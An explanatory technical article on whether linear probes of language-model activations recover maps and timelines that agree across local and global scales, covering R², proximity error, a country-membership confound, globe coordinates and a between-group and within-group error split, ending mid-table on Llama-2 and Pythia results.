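# Checking whether spatial and temporal representations recovered by probes agree across scales

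## What it means for a recovered map or timeline to agree across scales

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It isn't given a map or a calendar, but researchers can estimate a city's latitude and longitude fairly well by applying a simple regression to the numbers the model computes while processing a name like "Los Angeles". The same procedure estimates a historical figure's year of death from their name. When plotted, the estimates for tens of thousands of places look like a map of the world, and those for tens of thousands of people look like a timeline.

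A recovered map can be right at one scale and wrong at another. It may place Norway well to the north of Italy but scatter the towns within Norway at random. Similarly, a timeline may separate the thirteenth century from the twentieth but fail to order two people who died in the same decade. Whether the fine detail and the broad layout form one consistent map is a separate question from how accurate the map is on average, and the usual measure of accuracy barely reflects this consistency.

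### Activations, probes and R²

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The vector at any layer is therefore the initial vector plus all the updates so far, a sum that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the residual stream in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of methods for studying the internals of models. An activation is the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. In Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, an activation holds 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so researchers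 usually take the activation for a name such as "Canary Islands" at its last token, where the name is complete.

A probe is a small model trained on a language model's activations to predict a known property of the input, while the language model itself stays unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. Probes for coordinates and dates are usually linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results.

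Ridge regression is the standard way to choose the weights. Put the activations of $n$ names into a matrix $A$, one row per name, and their true coordinates or dates into a matrix $Y$. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, the study behind most later work on the subject, fit

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y .$$

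The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. A probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate can easily overfit its training names, and the penalty limits this. For a new name with activation $a$, the prediction is $a\hat{W}$, usually plus a constant.

The common score for a probe is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

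$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, a predictor that always outputs the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0. Researchers compute R² on names held out from fitting. A high value shows that a linear formula can extract the property from the activations but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses the property.

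The denominator measures how widely the true values spread over the whole dataset. Latitudes across the world spread over tens of degrees, so an error of three degrees barely affects the score, even though three degrees is more than 300 km and enough to reverse the north-south order of many pairs of towns.

### What agreement requires

Scale means the size of the distances or time spans being compared. For places, local scale covers anything from streets within a city to towns within a country, and global scale covers countries and continents. For dates, local scale covers days within a year or years within a decade, and global scale covers centuries. Local and global are relative to the dataset. The boroughs of New York form the broad layout in a dataset of the city's landmarks, but the distances between them are negligible in a dataset of the world. A group is a region or period that a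 researcher uses to divide the data, such as a country or a century.

A map that agrees across scales gets several things right at once, including which places are neighbours, even across a border. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) mentions Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but connected by a bridge. A map built from countries alone would pull the two cities hundreds of kilometres apart, towards the middle of Denmark and the middle of Sweden. Similarly, a timeline built from centuries alone would pull deaths in 1799 and 1801 much too far apart.

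For a recovered map to agree across scales, the groups must sit in the right places, with Norway north of Italy and Italy north of Kenya, and the items within each group must be in the right order and at the right relative distances. Both conditions must hold in one coordinate frame, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. There is a single map if the same weights that separate Norway from Kenya also separate northern Norway from southern Norway, and a step of 100 km north moves the prediction by the same amount in Norway and Kenya. If each country needs its own weights to recover its internal order, there are only unconnected local maps plus an index.

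The coordinate system is partly the researcher's choice. Gurnee and Tegmark predict latitude and longitude, which treats the Earth as a flat map. On the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, used the same dataset with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and fitted probes to three-dimensional coordinates on a sphere. The predictions missed by 535 miles on average, measured straight through the Earth. Both versions work reasonably well, so a linear probe's success in one coordinate system does not show that the model itself uses that system. Any agreement across scales is therefore relative to the coordinates in which it is measured.

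### Three countries and nine cities

Gurnee and Tegmark raise an argument against their own results that shows how a probe can get a good global score even if the model has no map. Suppose that a model's activations contain no positions, only membership features. These are orthogonal directions in activation space that each indicate whether a place belongs to some group, such as "is in Norway", "is in Italy" or "is in Kenya". A Norwegian city has the value 1 on the first of these and 0 on the other two.

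A linear probe can turn this into latitude by giving each country's feature a weight equal to the mean latitude of that country's cities, which is 64 for Norway, 42 for Italy and −1 for Kenya. (The ridge penalty would shrink these weights slightly.) The probe then places every city at its country's mean latitude. The table gives latitudes to the nearest degree, along with predictions from a second, imaginary probe. This one captures how far each city lies north or south of its country's mean but not where the country is, so it centres all three countries on the overall mean of 35.

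| City | True latitude | Country membership only | Position within country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stavanger, Norway | 59 | 64 | 30 |
| Trondheim, Norway | 63 | 64 | 34 |
| Tromsø, Norway | 70 | 64 | 41 |
| Palermo, Italy | 38 | 42 | 31 |
| Rome, Italy | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| Trento, Italy | 46 | 42 | 39 |
| Mombasa, Kenya | −4 | −1 | 32 |
| Nairobi, Kenya | −1 | −1 | 35 |
| Marsabit, Kenya | 2 | −1 | 38 |
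| R² | | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The squared distances of the nine latitudes from their mean add up to 6,670. The membership probe's squared errors add up to 112, so its R² is 1 − 112/6,670, or 0.98. Yet it can't order cities within a country because it gives them all the same prediction, even Stavanger and Tromsø, which are more than 1,100 km apart from south to north. The other probe puts every pair of cities in the same country in the right order and exactly the right distance apart, but its R² is 0.02. With countries this far apart, R² almost entirely measures how well a probe places countries.

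The membership probe also gets the order of the countries from the latitudes in its training data rather than from the activations. The activations represent the three countries as directions at right angles, which are all equally far from one another, so nothing in them puts Italy between Norway and Kenya. If the probe is trained on false data in which the Italian and Kenyan cities swap latitudes, it fits just as well, again with an R² of 0.98. A probe that could read only a single direction proportional to true latitude would reach an R² of 0.03 on the same false data.

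Real datasets closely resemble the toy one. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) took the 39,585 places that Gurnee and Tegmark released and tested a predictor that is given each place's true country and predicts that country's average coordinates. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, reached 0.88 for each on the places in Barenholtz's comparison. The probe's scores are high, but still lower than those of a predictor that knows which country each place is in and nothing about where it lies within that country.

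### Continuous position, membership, or a hierarchy

Two simple explanations are consistent with a high global score, and checking several scales is meant to tell them apart. The first is that the model encodes continuous position. Activations then vary smoothly with latitude and longitude, with each activation roughly equal to latitude times one direction, plus longitude times another, plus everything else the model stores about the place. The probe only has to find those directions and convert the units. The second is that the model encodes which group each place belongs to, and the probe supplies the geometry by giving each group a location, as in the toy example.

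In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of how continuous position could arise. They start from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other in text. For words such as months, years or place names, they assume that co-occurrence, corrected for how common each word is, depends only on the distance between the two in time or space. From this they prove that word embeddings take the form of waves. Months fall on a circle, years fall along a rippled curve, and a linear probe can recover the coordinate by combining waves of different lengths. Long waves give the coarse position and each shorter wave adds resolution, so the century and the year come from the same coordinate frame.

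The theory also carries a warning for anyone who tests local order. For a cyclical concept such as the months, with frequencies $k_n = \pi n$, the size of the $n$-th wave is approximately

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ describes how slowly co-occurrence falls off with distance. Shorter waves are weaker, and noise would drown them first. A model with truly continuous position could therefore place countries well and towns badly, and poor local order does not by itself prove the membership account. The pattern of the errors is more telling. Blur of this kind should take no notice of borders: Malmö would be as easy to confuse with Copenhagen as with a Swedish town at the same distance. Under pure membership, confusion is total inside a border and stops at it.

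Gurnee and Tegmark name a third possibility, a hierarchy of membership features that need not follow country lines. If the toy model gains one more feature, "is in northern Norway", which only Tromsø has, the probe predicts 70 for Tromsø and 61 for the other two Norwegian cities. It now gets some of the order within Norway right, and R² rises from 0.983 to 0.991. With features for provinces, coasts and districts, the predictions would come closer and closer to the true positions, though the activations would still contain only labels. Given enough labels, the hierarchy becomes hard to distinguish from a continuous map, and Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the real structure is a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail. Some order within countries therefore rules out the crudest membership account but not the hierarchy.

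### What rides on the answer for world models

Interest in these maps comes largely from a dispute over whether language models contain only statistics about words or also a world model. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers that learn games of chance, describes a world model as an internal state that approximates the state and dynamics of the process that produced the data. It counts the recovered coordinates as evidence for world models and calls them "approximately *metric* maps", as opposed to clusters of related words. Calling a map metric is a claim about distances, but if the membership account is right, the distances between countries come from the probe's training labels, and the activations contain clusters rather than a metric map.

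Gurnee and Tegmark say that the maps that probes recover are not themselves a dynamic causal model of the world, but that coherent representations at several scales are basic ingredients of one. Their claim therefore needs evidence that the representations are coherent across scales. Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy cannot provide it, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so word associations alone would group their names by country. A map should also show how places are arranged within a country and where that country lies relative to distant ones. Barenholtz concludes only that this kind of evidence is consistent with models either having or lacking world models, which seems the right reading of a single R² figure.

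Even if a recovered map agreed across every scale, that would settle only part of the dispute. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. The model contains a highly faithful internal map and uses it to navigate, but it navigates unreliably.

### From local relations to several scales

The concern with scale entered this literature in 2021, when Liétard and colleagues objected that probes of language models tended to check rather local relations, such as whether a named person is a writer, because the right answers are easy to obtain. They turned to geography because the true layout of the whole world is known. They used a local task (deciding whether two countries share a border) and a global one (predicting the coordinates of cities and countries) to test how far the models' representations were isomorphic to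 the physical world, meaning that they preserve its layout. The models did well on borders but missed coordinates by thousands of kilometres. The paper used "local" to describe the kind of relation, a single fact about one item or pair, more than distance in kilometres.

Two years later Gurnee and Tegmark tested linear probes on places in the world, the United States and New York City, and on dates spanning three millennia, seven decades and a single decade. The probes worked on all six sets, to varying degrees. Because Gurnee and Tegmark trained a separate probe for each set, these results show that information exists at each scale but leave open whether a single frame covers every scale from street to continent. They also tested for the membership problem by leaving whole countries and periods out of training, and considered the results weak evidence for real spatial features.

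In 2026, Barenholtz returned to two of the six sets and separated how items are sorted into groups from how they are ordered within each group. The models were Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, which date from 2023 and are small and weak by 2026 standards. Barenholtz notes that larger models may encode more than coarse sorting. The globe probe used the newer Llama-3, but its single worldwide average does not distinguish between recovering a country's position and recovering a town's.

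## Choosing places, dates and coordinates, and fitting the probe

Much of the research on recovered maps and timelines uses six lists of names that Gurnee and Tegmark compiled in 2023. Three lists contain places, and three contain people, works or headlines with dates. For each list, the table gives the R² on held-out names for probes trained on that list, using a layer 60% of the way through Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama-2 model.

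| List | Names | Span | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | whole Earth | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | one city | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | deaths from 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | releases from 1950 to 2020 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
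| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 2010 to 2020 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The world list comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and mixes towns with natural features and buildings. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020, because a model may well not know them. The US list adds counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York list comes from the city government's records of places such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing, most of them little known outside the city. The list of historical figures has at most 350 people per decade, chosen by a rough measure of fame.

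### Fitting the probes

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model on its own and saved the activation of its last token at every layer. They fitted a ridge probe to each layer's activations and chose the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate penalty, they predicted each training name's coordinates or date with a probe fitted to all the other names, and they kept the penalty with the smallest error.

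R² rises steadily through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Barenholtz found that before the first layer, Llama-2-7B already gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, although the activation there is only the fixed vector for the last fragment of the name. Most names have several fragments, so later layers have to combine them before the model can identify the place. Trying every layer and reporting the one that does best on the test names can inflate the score. Barenholtz avoided this by choosing the layer using names set aside from the training data, and came within about 0.01 of the published Llama-2-7B scores for world places and historical figures.

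The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 hidden units. Across the three Llama-2 sizes and six lists, it improves R² over the linear probe by at most 0.020, and on New York it does worse at all three sizes. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly. The comparison doesn't help distinguish a continuous map from country labels, because a linear probe can turn labels into coordinates just as easily. The result also doesn't hold for every model. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), which uses synthetic maps, a nonlinear probe recovers positions much more accurately than a linear one.

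Prompts, such as a request for a place's latitude and longitude or a note that it was in New York, made surprisingly little difference to Llama-2-70B's probe scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them less. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to each headline and probing that token, which suggests that the full stop's activation summarises the sentence.

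In some newer models, probe results depend much more on the prompt. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, probed seven open models, including Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3, for the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. They used prompts about what lies near an object, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and kept only the eight directions along which the activations varied most. In six of the seven models, they predicted the positions of objects left out of the fit, with R² reaching 0.65 to 0.85. With general prompts, such as "X was named after", almost none of this information remained in those eight directions. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, did poorly in the probe test but placed over 70% of the objects within one degree when asked directly for coordinates, so a low probe score doesn't show that a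 model lacks the knowledge.

A similar effect appears with photographs. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of ridge probe to models that take images as well as text. Without a text prompt, R² for Gemma 3 fell through the later layers, in some cases below zero. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL to guess the coordinates, R² on landmarks rose to as much as 0.88. In that set-up the last token comes just before the answer, so its activation may already contain the guess. A probe on a bare name measures what the model computes without any request for a location. Comparisons across scales should therefore use the same prompt and token position at every scale.

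### What has been run on newer models

The scores in the table are from 2023, and none of the later studies described here reruns all six lists. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) probes the world list in models of many sizes, with the prompt "Where is X in the world?" For dates, *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) predicts birth years from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and *The Other Mind* (2025) fits probes to distances between years in the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) still uses Llama-2-7B for US places and release dates.

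*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence at city scale. Chu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings, and then probed the activations for coordinates. The probes had larger errors on the original models than on the trained ones. When the researchers clustered the original models' activations and plotted them on a map of Los Angeles, the clusters were scattered almost at random. This suggests that current models of moderate size still have little usable spatial order within a city. But the test used locations from listings rather than the names of known landmarks, so it does not replace the New York result.

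Larger commercial models answer less accurately at finer geographic scales. *GPSBench* (2026) tests whether models can match coordinates to places. Gemini-2.5-Pro was right about the country 96.5% of the time, the province 72.9% and the city 23.0%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. These results measure answers rather than activations, and cities are harder to name than countries because there are many more of them. Still, the results give no reason to assume that the local problem is limited to Llama-2.

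### Why R² does not compare across scales

It is tempting to conclude from the table that Llama-2-70B has a good map of the world and a poor one of New York. R² can't establish this, because it measures a probe's error against the spread of its own dataset. If $e$ is the typical (root-mean-square) error and $s$ the standard deviation of the true values, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{e}{s}\right)^2 .$$

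The next table uses invented but plausible values of $s$ for north-south position. One column applies the same 20 km error to all three lists. The other gives the errors implied by Llama-2-70B's scores, treating them as scores for north-south position alone.

| List | Invented spread | R² if the error is 20 km | Error that gives the 70B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,500 km | 0.9999 | about 750 km |
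| United States | 550 km | 0.999 | about 200 km |
| New York City | 10 km | −3.0 | about 8 km |

An error of 20 km is almost perfect on the world list, but in New York it is twice the 10 km error from predicting the middle of the city for every place. The New York probe has the smallest error in kilometres of the three, but also the lowest R². It isn't the best probe, because it improves on a constant guess by only 2 km, while the world probe cuts the error of a constant guess by more than two-thirds.

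Even within one dataset, R² doesn't determine how far off a typical prediction is. On the world places that Barenholtz could match to Wikipedia articles, Pythia-2.8B and a set of static embeddings of those articles both had an R² of about 0.8, but the median error was 1,192 km for Pythia and 2,448 km for the static embeddings. R² squares the errors, so a few very large misses can offset many good predictions. The median error in kilometres or years is worth reporting alongside R².

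The lists differ in size as well as spread. The New York probe had roughly 16,000 training names and the world probe about 32,000. Both had 8,192 weights per coordinate, so the New York probe was easier to overfit. The New York places are also less famous, so a low score could mean that the model has no fine-grained map of the city, or that it has one but hasn't learned where a particular public school belongs on it.

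Comparing gains in R² can also mislead, because the ranking depends on how the gains are measured. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, R² rises most for New York (0.140, compared with 0.065 for the United States and 0.030 for the world), which suggests that larger models mainly add local detail. But New York improves least as a share of the variance that the smaller model left unexplained (18%, compared with 32% for the United States and 25% for the world). Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Their New York scores are compatible with that but don't establish a trend towards it.

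Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading a probe's score against two reference points. The floor is the R² that simple features of the input already allow, and the ceiling is the best R² that anyone could achieve from the full input. Garg then calculates

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}},$$

the share of the available range that the probe recovers. In one experiment, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and then tested them on data in which noise in the individual studies mattered more. The probe's R² for one quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a worse representation. But the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, and $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data contained less information to recover.

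Place names have the same problem. "Borden Avenue Bridge" contains the name of a street, which raises the floor, whereas a name shared by several buildings lowers the ceiling. The relative size of these effects can differ a lot between a list of world cities and a list of New York schools.

### When proximity error is the better measure

Gurnee and Tegmark also use a rank-based score called proximity error. A place's proximity error is the fraction of all entities whose predictions are closer to the place's true location than its own prediction is. For example, if a list has 1,000 places and 40 of the others have predictions closer to the real Boston than Boston's own prediction, Boston's proximity error is 0.04. Random predictions give an average proximity error of 0.5.

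Proximity error adapts to how densely places are packed. An error of 500 km on the US East Coast can put a city beyond dozens of others, whereas in Siberia it may not change which place is nearest. Proximity error is therefore better than error in kilometres for questions about neighbours or order, and its chance level is 0.5 for every list. Llama-2-70B averages 0.071 on world places, 0.121 on US places and 0.262 in New York. These averages give equal weight to each country, state or borough. New York is still the weakest case, but clearly better than chance. The 7B model also averages 0.071 on the world list, so its lower R² there doesn't correspond to a worse ranking.

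Proximity error can be very low for a probe that recovers only each place's country, so a low value doesn't show that the probe also works within countries. In the example with nine cities in Norway, Italy and Kenya, such a probe has an error of exactly zero. All three Norwegian predictions coincide, so none is closer to Tromsø than Tromsø's own, and the Italian and Kenyan predictions are much farther away. If the predictions were scattered slightly around each country's mean, there would be no ties, but a country with 4% of the places would still have an error of only about 0.02. Ranking each prediction only against others from the same country fixes this, because a probe that recovers only the country then scores 0.5, the chance level.

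### Latitude and longitude, or a globe

Longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific. Two points on the equator at 179.9° east and 179.9° west are 22 km apart, but as training targets they differ by 359.8 degrees. When a probe can't distinguish which side of the line a Fijian island is on, it can reduce its squared error by predicting a longitude near zero, halfway round the world. A degree of longitude also covers less distance farther from the equator. It is 111 km in Nairobi but only about 39 km in Tromsø, yet ridge regression penalises a one-degree error equally in both places.

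Coordinates on a globe avoid both problems. A place at latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$ becomes a point in three dimensions:

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\varphi .$$

Points on either side of the seam now have nearly the same coordinates. As *Tessellating The Earth* (2026) notes, the dot product of two such points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it measures how close they are anywhere on the sphere. A linear probe's predictions usually fall slightly inside or outside the sphere, so a researcher has to scale them to its surface before converting them to latitude and longitude.

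This is the version that jacob_drori fitted to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average error was about 860 km in a straight line through the Earth, and the distance along the surface is less than 1 km longer. Between opposite points on the globe, the difference is more than 7,000 km. A bigger concern is that jacob_drori first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't name their country. That makes sense for a study of places the model has learned about, but it also removes many of the places that a probe would put in the wrong country, so the result isn't comparable with errors on the full list.

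Some researchers prefer a flat map. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which treats city coordinates as a pure geometry problem, started with a sphere and then switched to flat coordinates. It argues that a model must build its own internal geometry from names that begin in random positions, so there is no reason to expect any particular shape, and that flat coordinates are convenient for linear probes. This is reasonable for a model that learns an artificial world. For real places, the choice affects what counts as the same direction. Moving north always changes latitude in the same way, but on a globe it changes $x$, $y$ and $z$ in different proportions in Norway and Kenya. A linear map can't fit both systems exactly. Both work about equally well for Llama models, but this mainly shows that errors of several hundred kilometres are too large to tell them apart.

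The night sky provides a clearer test, because a star chart has the same kind of seam. Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the distances between objects in activation space with the distances along each coordinate of a sphere and of a flat chart. The sphere explained the activation distances well, but the flat chart's longitude-like coordinate, which jumps at the seam, added nothing to the explanation. For stars, at least, the newer models' leading directions fit a sphere and not a flat chart.

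*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether longitude on Earth forms a loop in a model's embeddings. It uses output embeddings, the vectors that a model such as Google's text-embedding-004 returns for a piece of text, instead of internal activations. The method needs no trained probe. It adds up the vector differences between pairs of places from opposite ends of a range to form an axis, then ranks the other places along it. Feuerstein and colleagues divided well-known cities into three arcs and compared each ranking with the true order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

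| Arc | Kendall's τ | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 0.79 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 0.70 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan, across the seam | 0.848 | 0.931 |

The arc that crosses the seam has the best order, and Feuerstein and colleagues cautiously suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. I would put less weight on this result because the Pacific has few large cities, so most of the places on this arc lie near one end or the other. A model could get much of the order right just by separating Asia and Oceania from the Americas. The text also included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States". Three well-ordered arcs form a loop only if they join up in one coordinate frame, which this test does not check. Feuerstein and colleagues are still working on a circular projection.

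The choice of coordinates matters much less for checks within a country. Over a small area, the three globe coordinates are almost linear functions of latitude and longitude, so a linear probe can use either. The simplest local target is the distance in kilometres east and north of a central point, which puts both directions on the same scale. Degrees do not, since in New York a degree of longitude is 84 km and a degree of latitude is 111 km.

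### Data faults that imitate or hide local detail

Some place names include part of their location. About a quarter of the names in the raw world list ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state. The last token's activation can still depend on "Iowa" earlier in the name. A probe can then place the county in the right state even if the model has never encountered the county, although the state's name doesn't help locate it within Iowa. To find out how much of a score comes from such names, one can compute it separately for names with and without a state or country.

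Removing the state causes the opposite problem, because ambiguous names make a model's local map look worse than it is. The United States has 31 Washington Counties, and without more context an activation can't correspond to the right one. Gurnee and Tegmark removed duplicate county and city names from the US list, except where one place had at least twice the population of the next largest. Feuerstein and colleagues found that the recovered position of the Statue of Liberty was far from its true one, and suggest that its many replicas or the ordinary words in its name may be responsible.

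Related items can also leak information from the training set into the test set. New York University and LaGuardia Airport each appear in the New York list as several buildings. If these were split between the training and test sets, a probe could place the test buildings by learning where "LaGuardia" is, and its score would overstate how much detail about the city it had recovered. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all the buildings of a complex on the same side of the split. They also kept each artist's or author's works together, since a band's songs tend to come out within a few years of each other.

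A random split leaks a little information even between unrelated places, because most test places have close neighbours in the training set. Chu and colleagues found that the better of two methods depended on how they split the data. They trained one version of gpt-oss-20b on coordinates written as text and another on continuous location codes. At Los Angeles locations in the training data, the text version's descriptions were slightly closer to the real ones (0.558 against 0.556 on a similarity score). In parts of the city left out of training, the continuous version's descriptions were closer (0.552 against 0.533).

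Uneven sampling is harder to fix. The world list comes from English Wikipedia and leans towards English-speaking countries, with many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A probe could learn that names ending in "station" belong at British latitudes. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for such effects by leaving a whole type of entity out of the probe's training data. On the world list, Llama-2-70B's proximity error for the types they tested rose from 0.113 to 0.147, so most of the map carries over from one type to another. On the list of songs, films and books, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The dates were still ordered well, and they attribute the errors to an overall shift that occurs because the types are not equally common in every period.

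Locatelli and colleagues divided the Earth into cells based on administrative boundaries, merged cells with too few photographs, and took at most five photographs from each resulting cell. This stops heavily photographed cities such as Paris or New York from dominating the fit, but it leaves few examples within any one city. A balanced sample like this works for testing the global layout, but a local test needs many places from the same area. One dataset can support both tests only if it is large enough to provide a balanced sample of the world and dense samples within several regions.

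## Splitting the error into between-group and within-group parts

R² combines the error from putting a whole country in the wrong position with the error from misplacing locations within the country relative to each other. Because R² uses squared errors, simple arithmetic can separate the two exactly. The calculation needs only the probe's predictions for held-out names and a label for each name's country or century.

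### How squared error divides

Let $y_i$ be the true latitude of place $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$ the error. Group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the held-out places, and $\bar{e}_g$ is their average error. Then

$$\sum_i e_i^2 = \sum_g n_g \bar{e}_g^{\,2} + \sum_g \sum_{i \in g} (e_i - \bar{e}_g)^2 .$$

The sum containing $n_g$ is the between-group error, which depends only on how far each group's average prediction is from its average true position. The double sum is the within-group error, which would remain after shifting all of a group's predictions by the same amount to make their average correct. There is no cross term because each group's deviations from its own average sum to zero.

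The variation in the true values divides in the same way:

$$\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 = \sum_g n_g (\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2 + \sum_g \sum_{i \in g} (y_i - \bar{y}_g)^2 .$$

Both equations also hold for points on a globe, with squared straight-line distances in place of squared differences. They don't hold for absolute errors or medians.

The table applies the split to the nine cities used earlier, with predictions from an invented probe that makes both kinds of mistake.

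| City | True latitude | Prediction | Error | Country's average error | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stavanger, Norway | 59 | 52 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Trondheim, Norway | 63 | 67 | −4 | 4 | −8 |
| Tromsø, Norway | 70 | 61 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Palermo, Italy | 38 | 47 | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Rome, Italy | 42 | 35 | 7 | −2 | 9 |
| Trento, Italy | 46 | 50 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Mombasa, Kenya | −4 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
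| Nairobi, Kenya | −1 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Marsabit, Kenya | 2 | 8 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Sum of squares | | | 346 | 72 | 274 |

The true latitudes have a total sum of squares of 6,670, so the probe's R² is 0.95. Only 112 of the 6,670 is variation within countries, and the probe's within-country error is 274, more than twice that. Guessing each country's true mean latitude for all its cities would therefore give a much smaller within-country error than the probe does.

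### The measurement, step by step

A researcher can get the whole split from four numbers, all computed on the same held-out items.

1. The between-group share, η², is the between-group part of the true variation divided by the total. It is the highest R² that a predictor can reach if it gives every member of a group the same value.

2. The group-mean oracle predicts each item's group mean, as calculated from the training data. Its R² falls slightly below η², because training and test means differ a little:

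$$R^2_{\text{oracle}} = \eta^2 - \frac{\sum_g n_g (\bar{y}_g - \bar{y}_g^{\text{train}})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2} .$$

3. The within-group correlation compares predictions with true values after subtracting each group's mean from both:

$$r_W = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{g(i)})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}}_{g(i)})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{g(i)})^2 \; \sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}}_{g(i)})^2}} .$$

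4. The group-averaged R², written $R^2_G$, is the score after replacing each prediction with the mean prediction for its true group. This step removes all of the probe's detail within groups and keeps its placement of the groups.

As shares of the total variance, the between-group error is $\eta^2 - R^2_G$, and the within-group error is whatever remains of $1 - R^2$. Dividing the within-group error by the true within-group variance gives an R² for the fine detail alone:

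$$R^2_W = 1 - \frac{\text{within-group error}}{1 - \eta^2} = -\frac{R^2_G - R^2}{1 - \eta^2} .$$

The sign of the within-group score $R^2_W$ doesn't depend on the exact value of η². It is negative if replacing each prediction with the mean prediction for its group raises R². For the nine cities, this replacement raises R² from 0.948 to 0.972, and $R^2_W$ is −1.4.

The nine predictions still have a within-group correlation of 0.41. A correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the truth, however widely they spread, whereas R² counts excess spread as error. Shrinking the invented probe's deviations from each country's mean by the best common factor would raise $R^2_W$ from −1.4 to $r_W^2$, or 0.17. Reporting both the correlation and $R^2_W$ distinguishes a probe with no local order from one with some order but too much spread.

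### Results for Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B

Barenholtz measured this on the world places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released, using their training and test split. The test set included only names with at least one word in the vocabulary of GloVe, a set of static embeddings, so that every method was tested on the same names. That left 6,690 places and 7,316 people. In the table, paired values are for latitude and longitude, and the oracle is given the true country of each place or the true century of each person.

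| | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | Group-mean oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, R² | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
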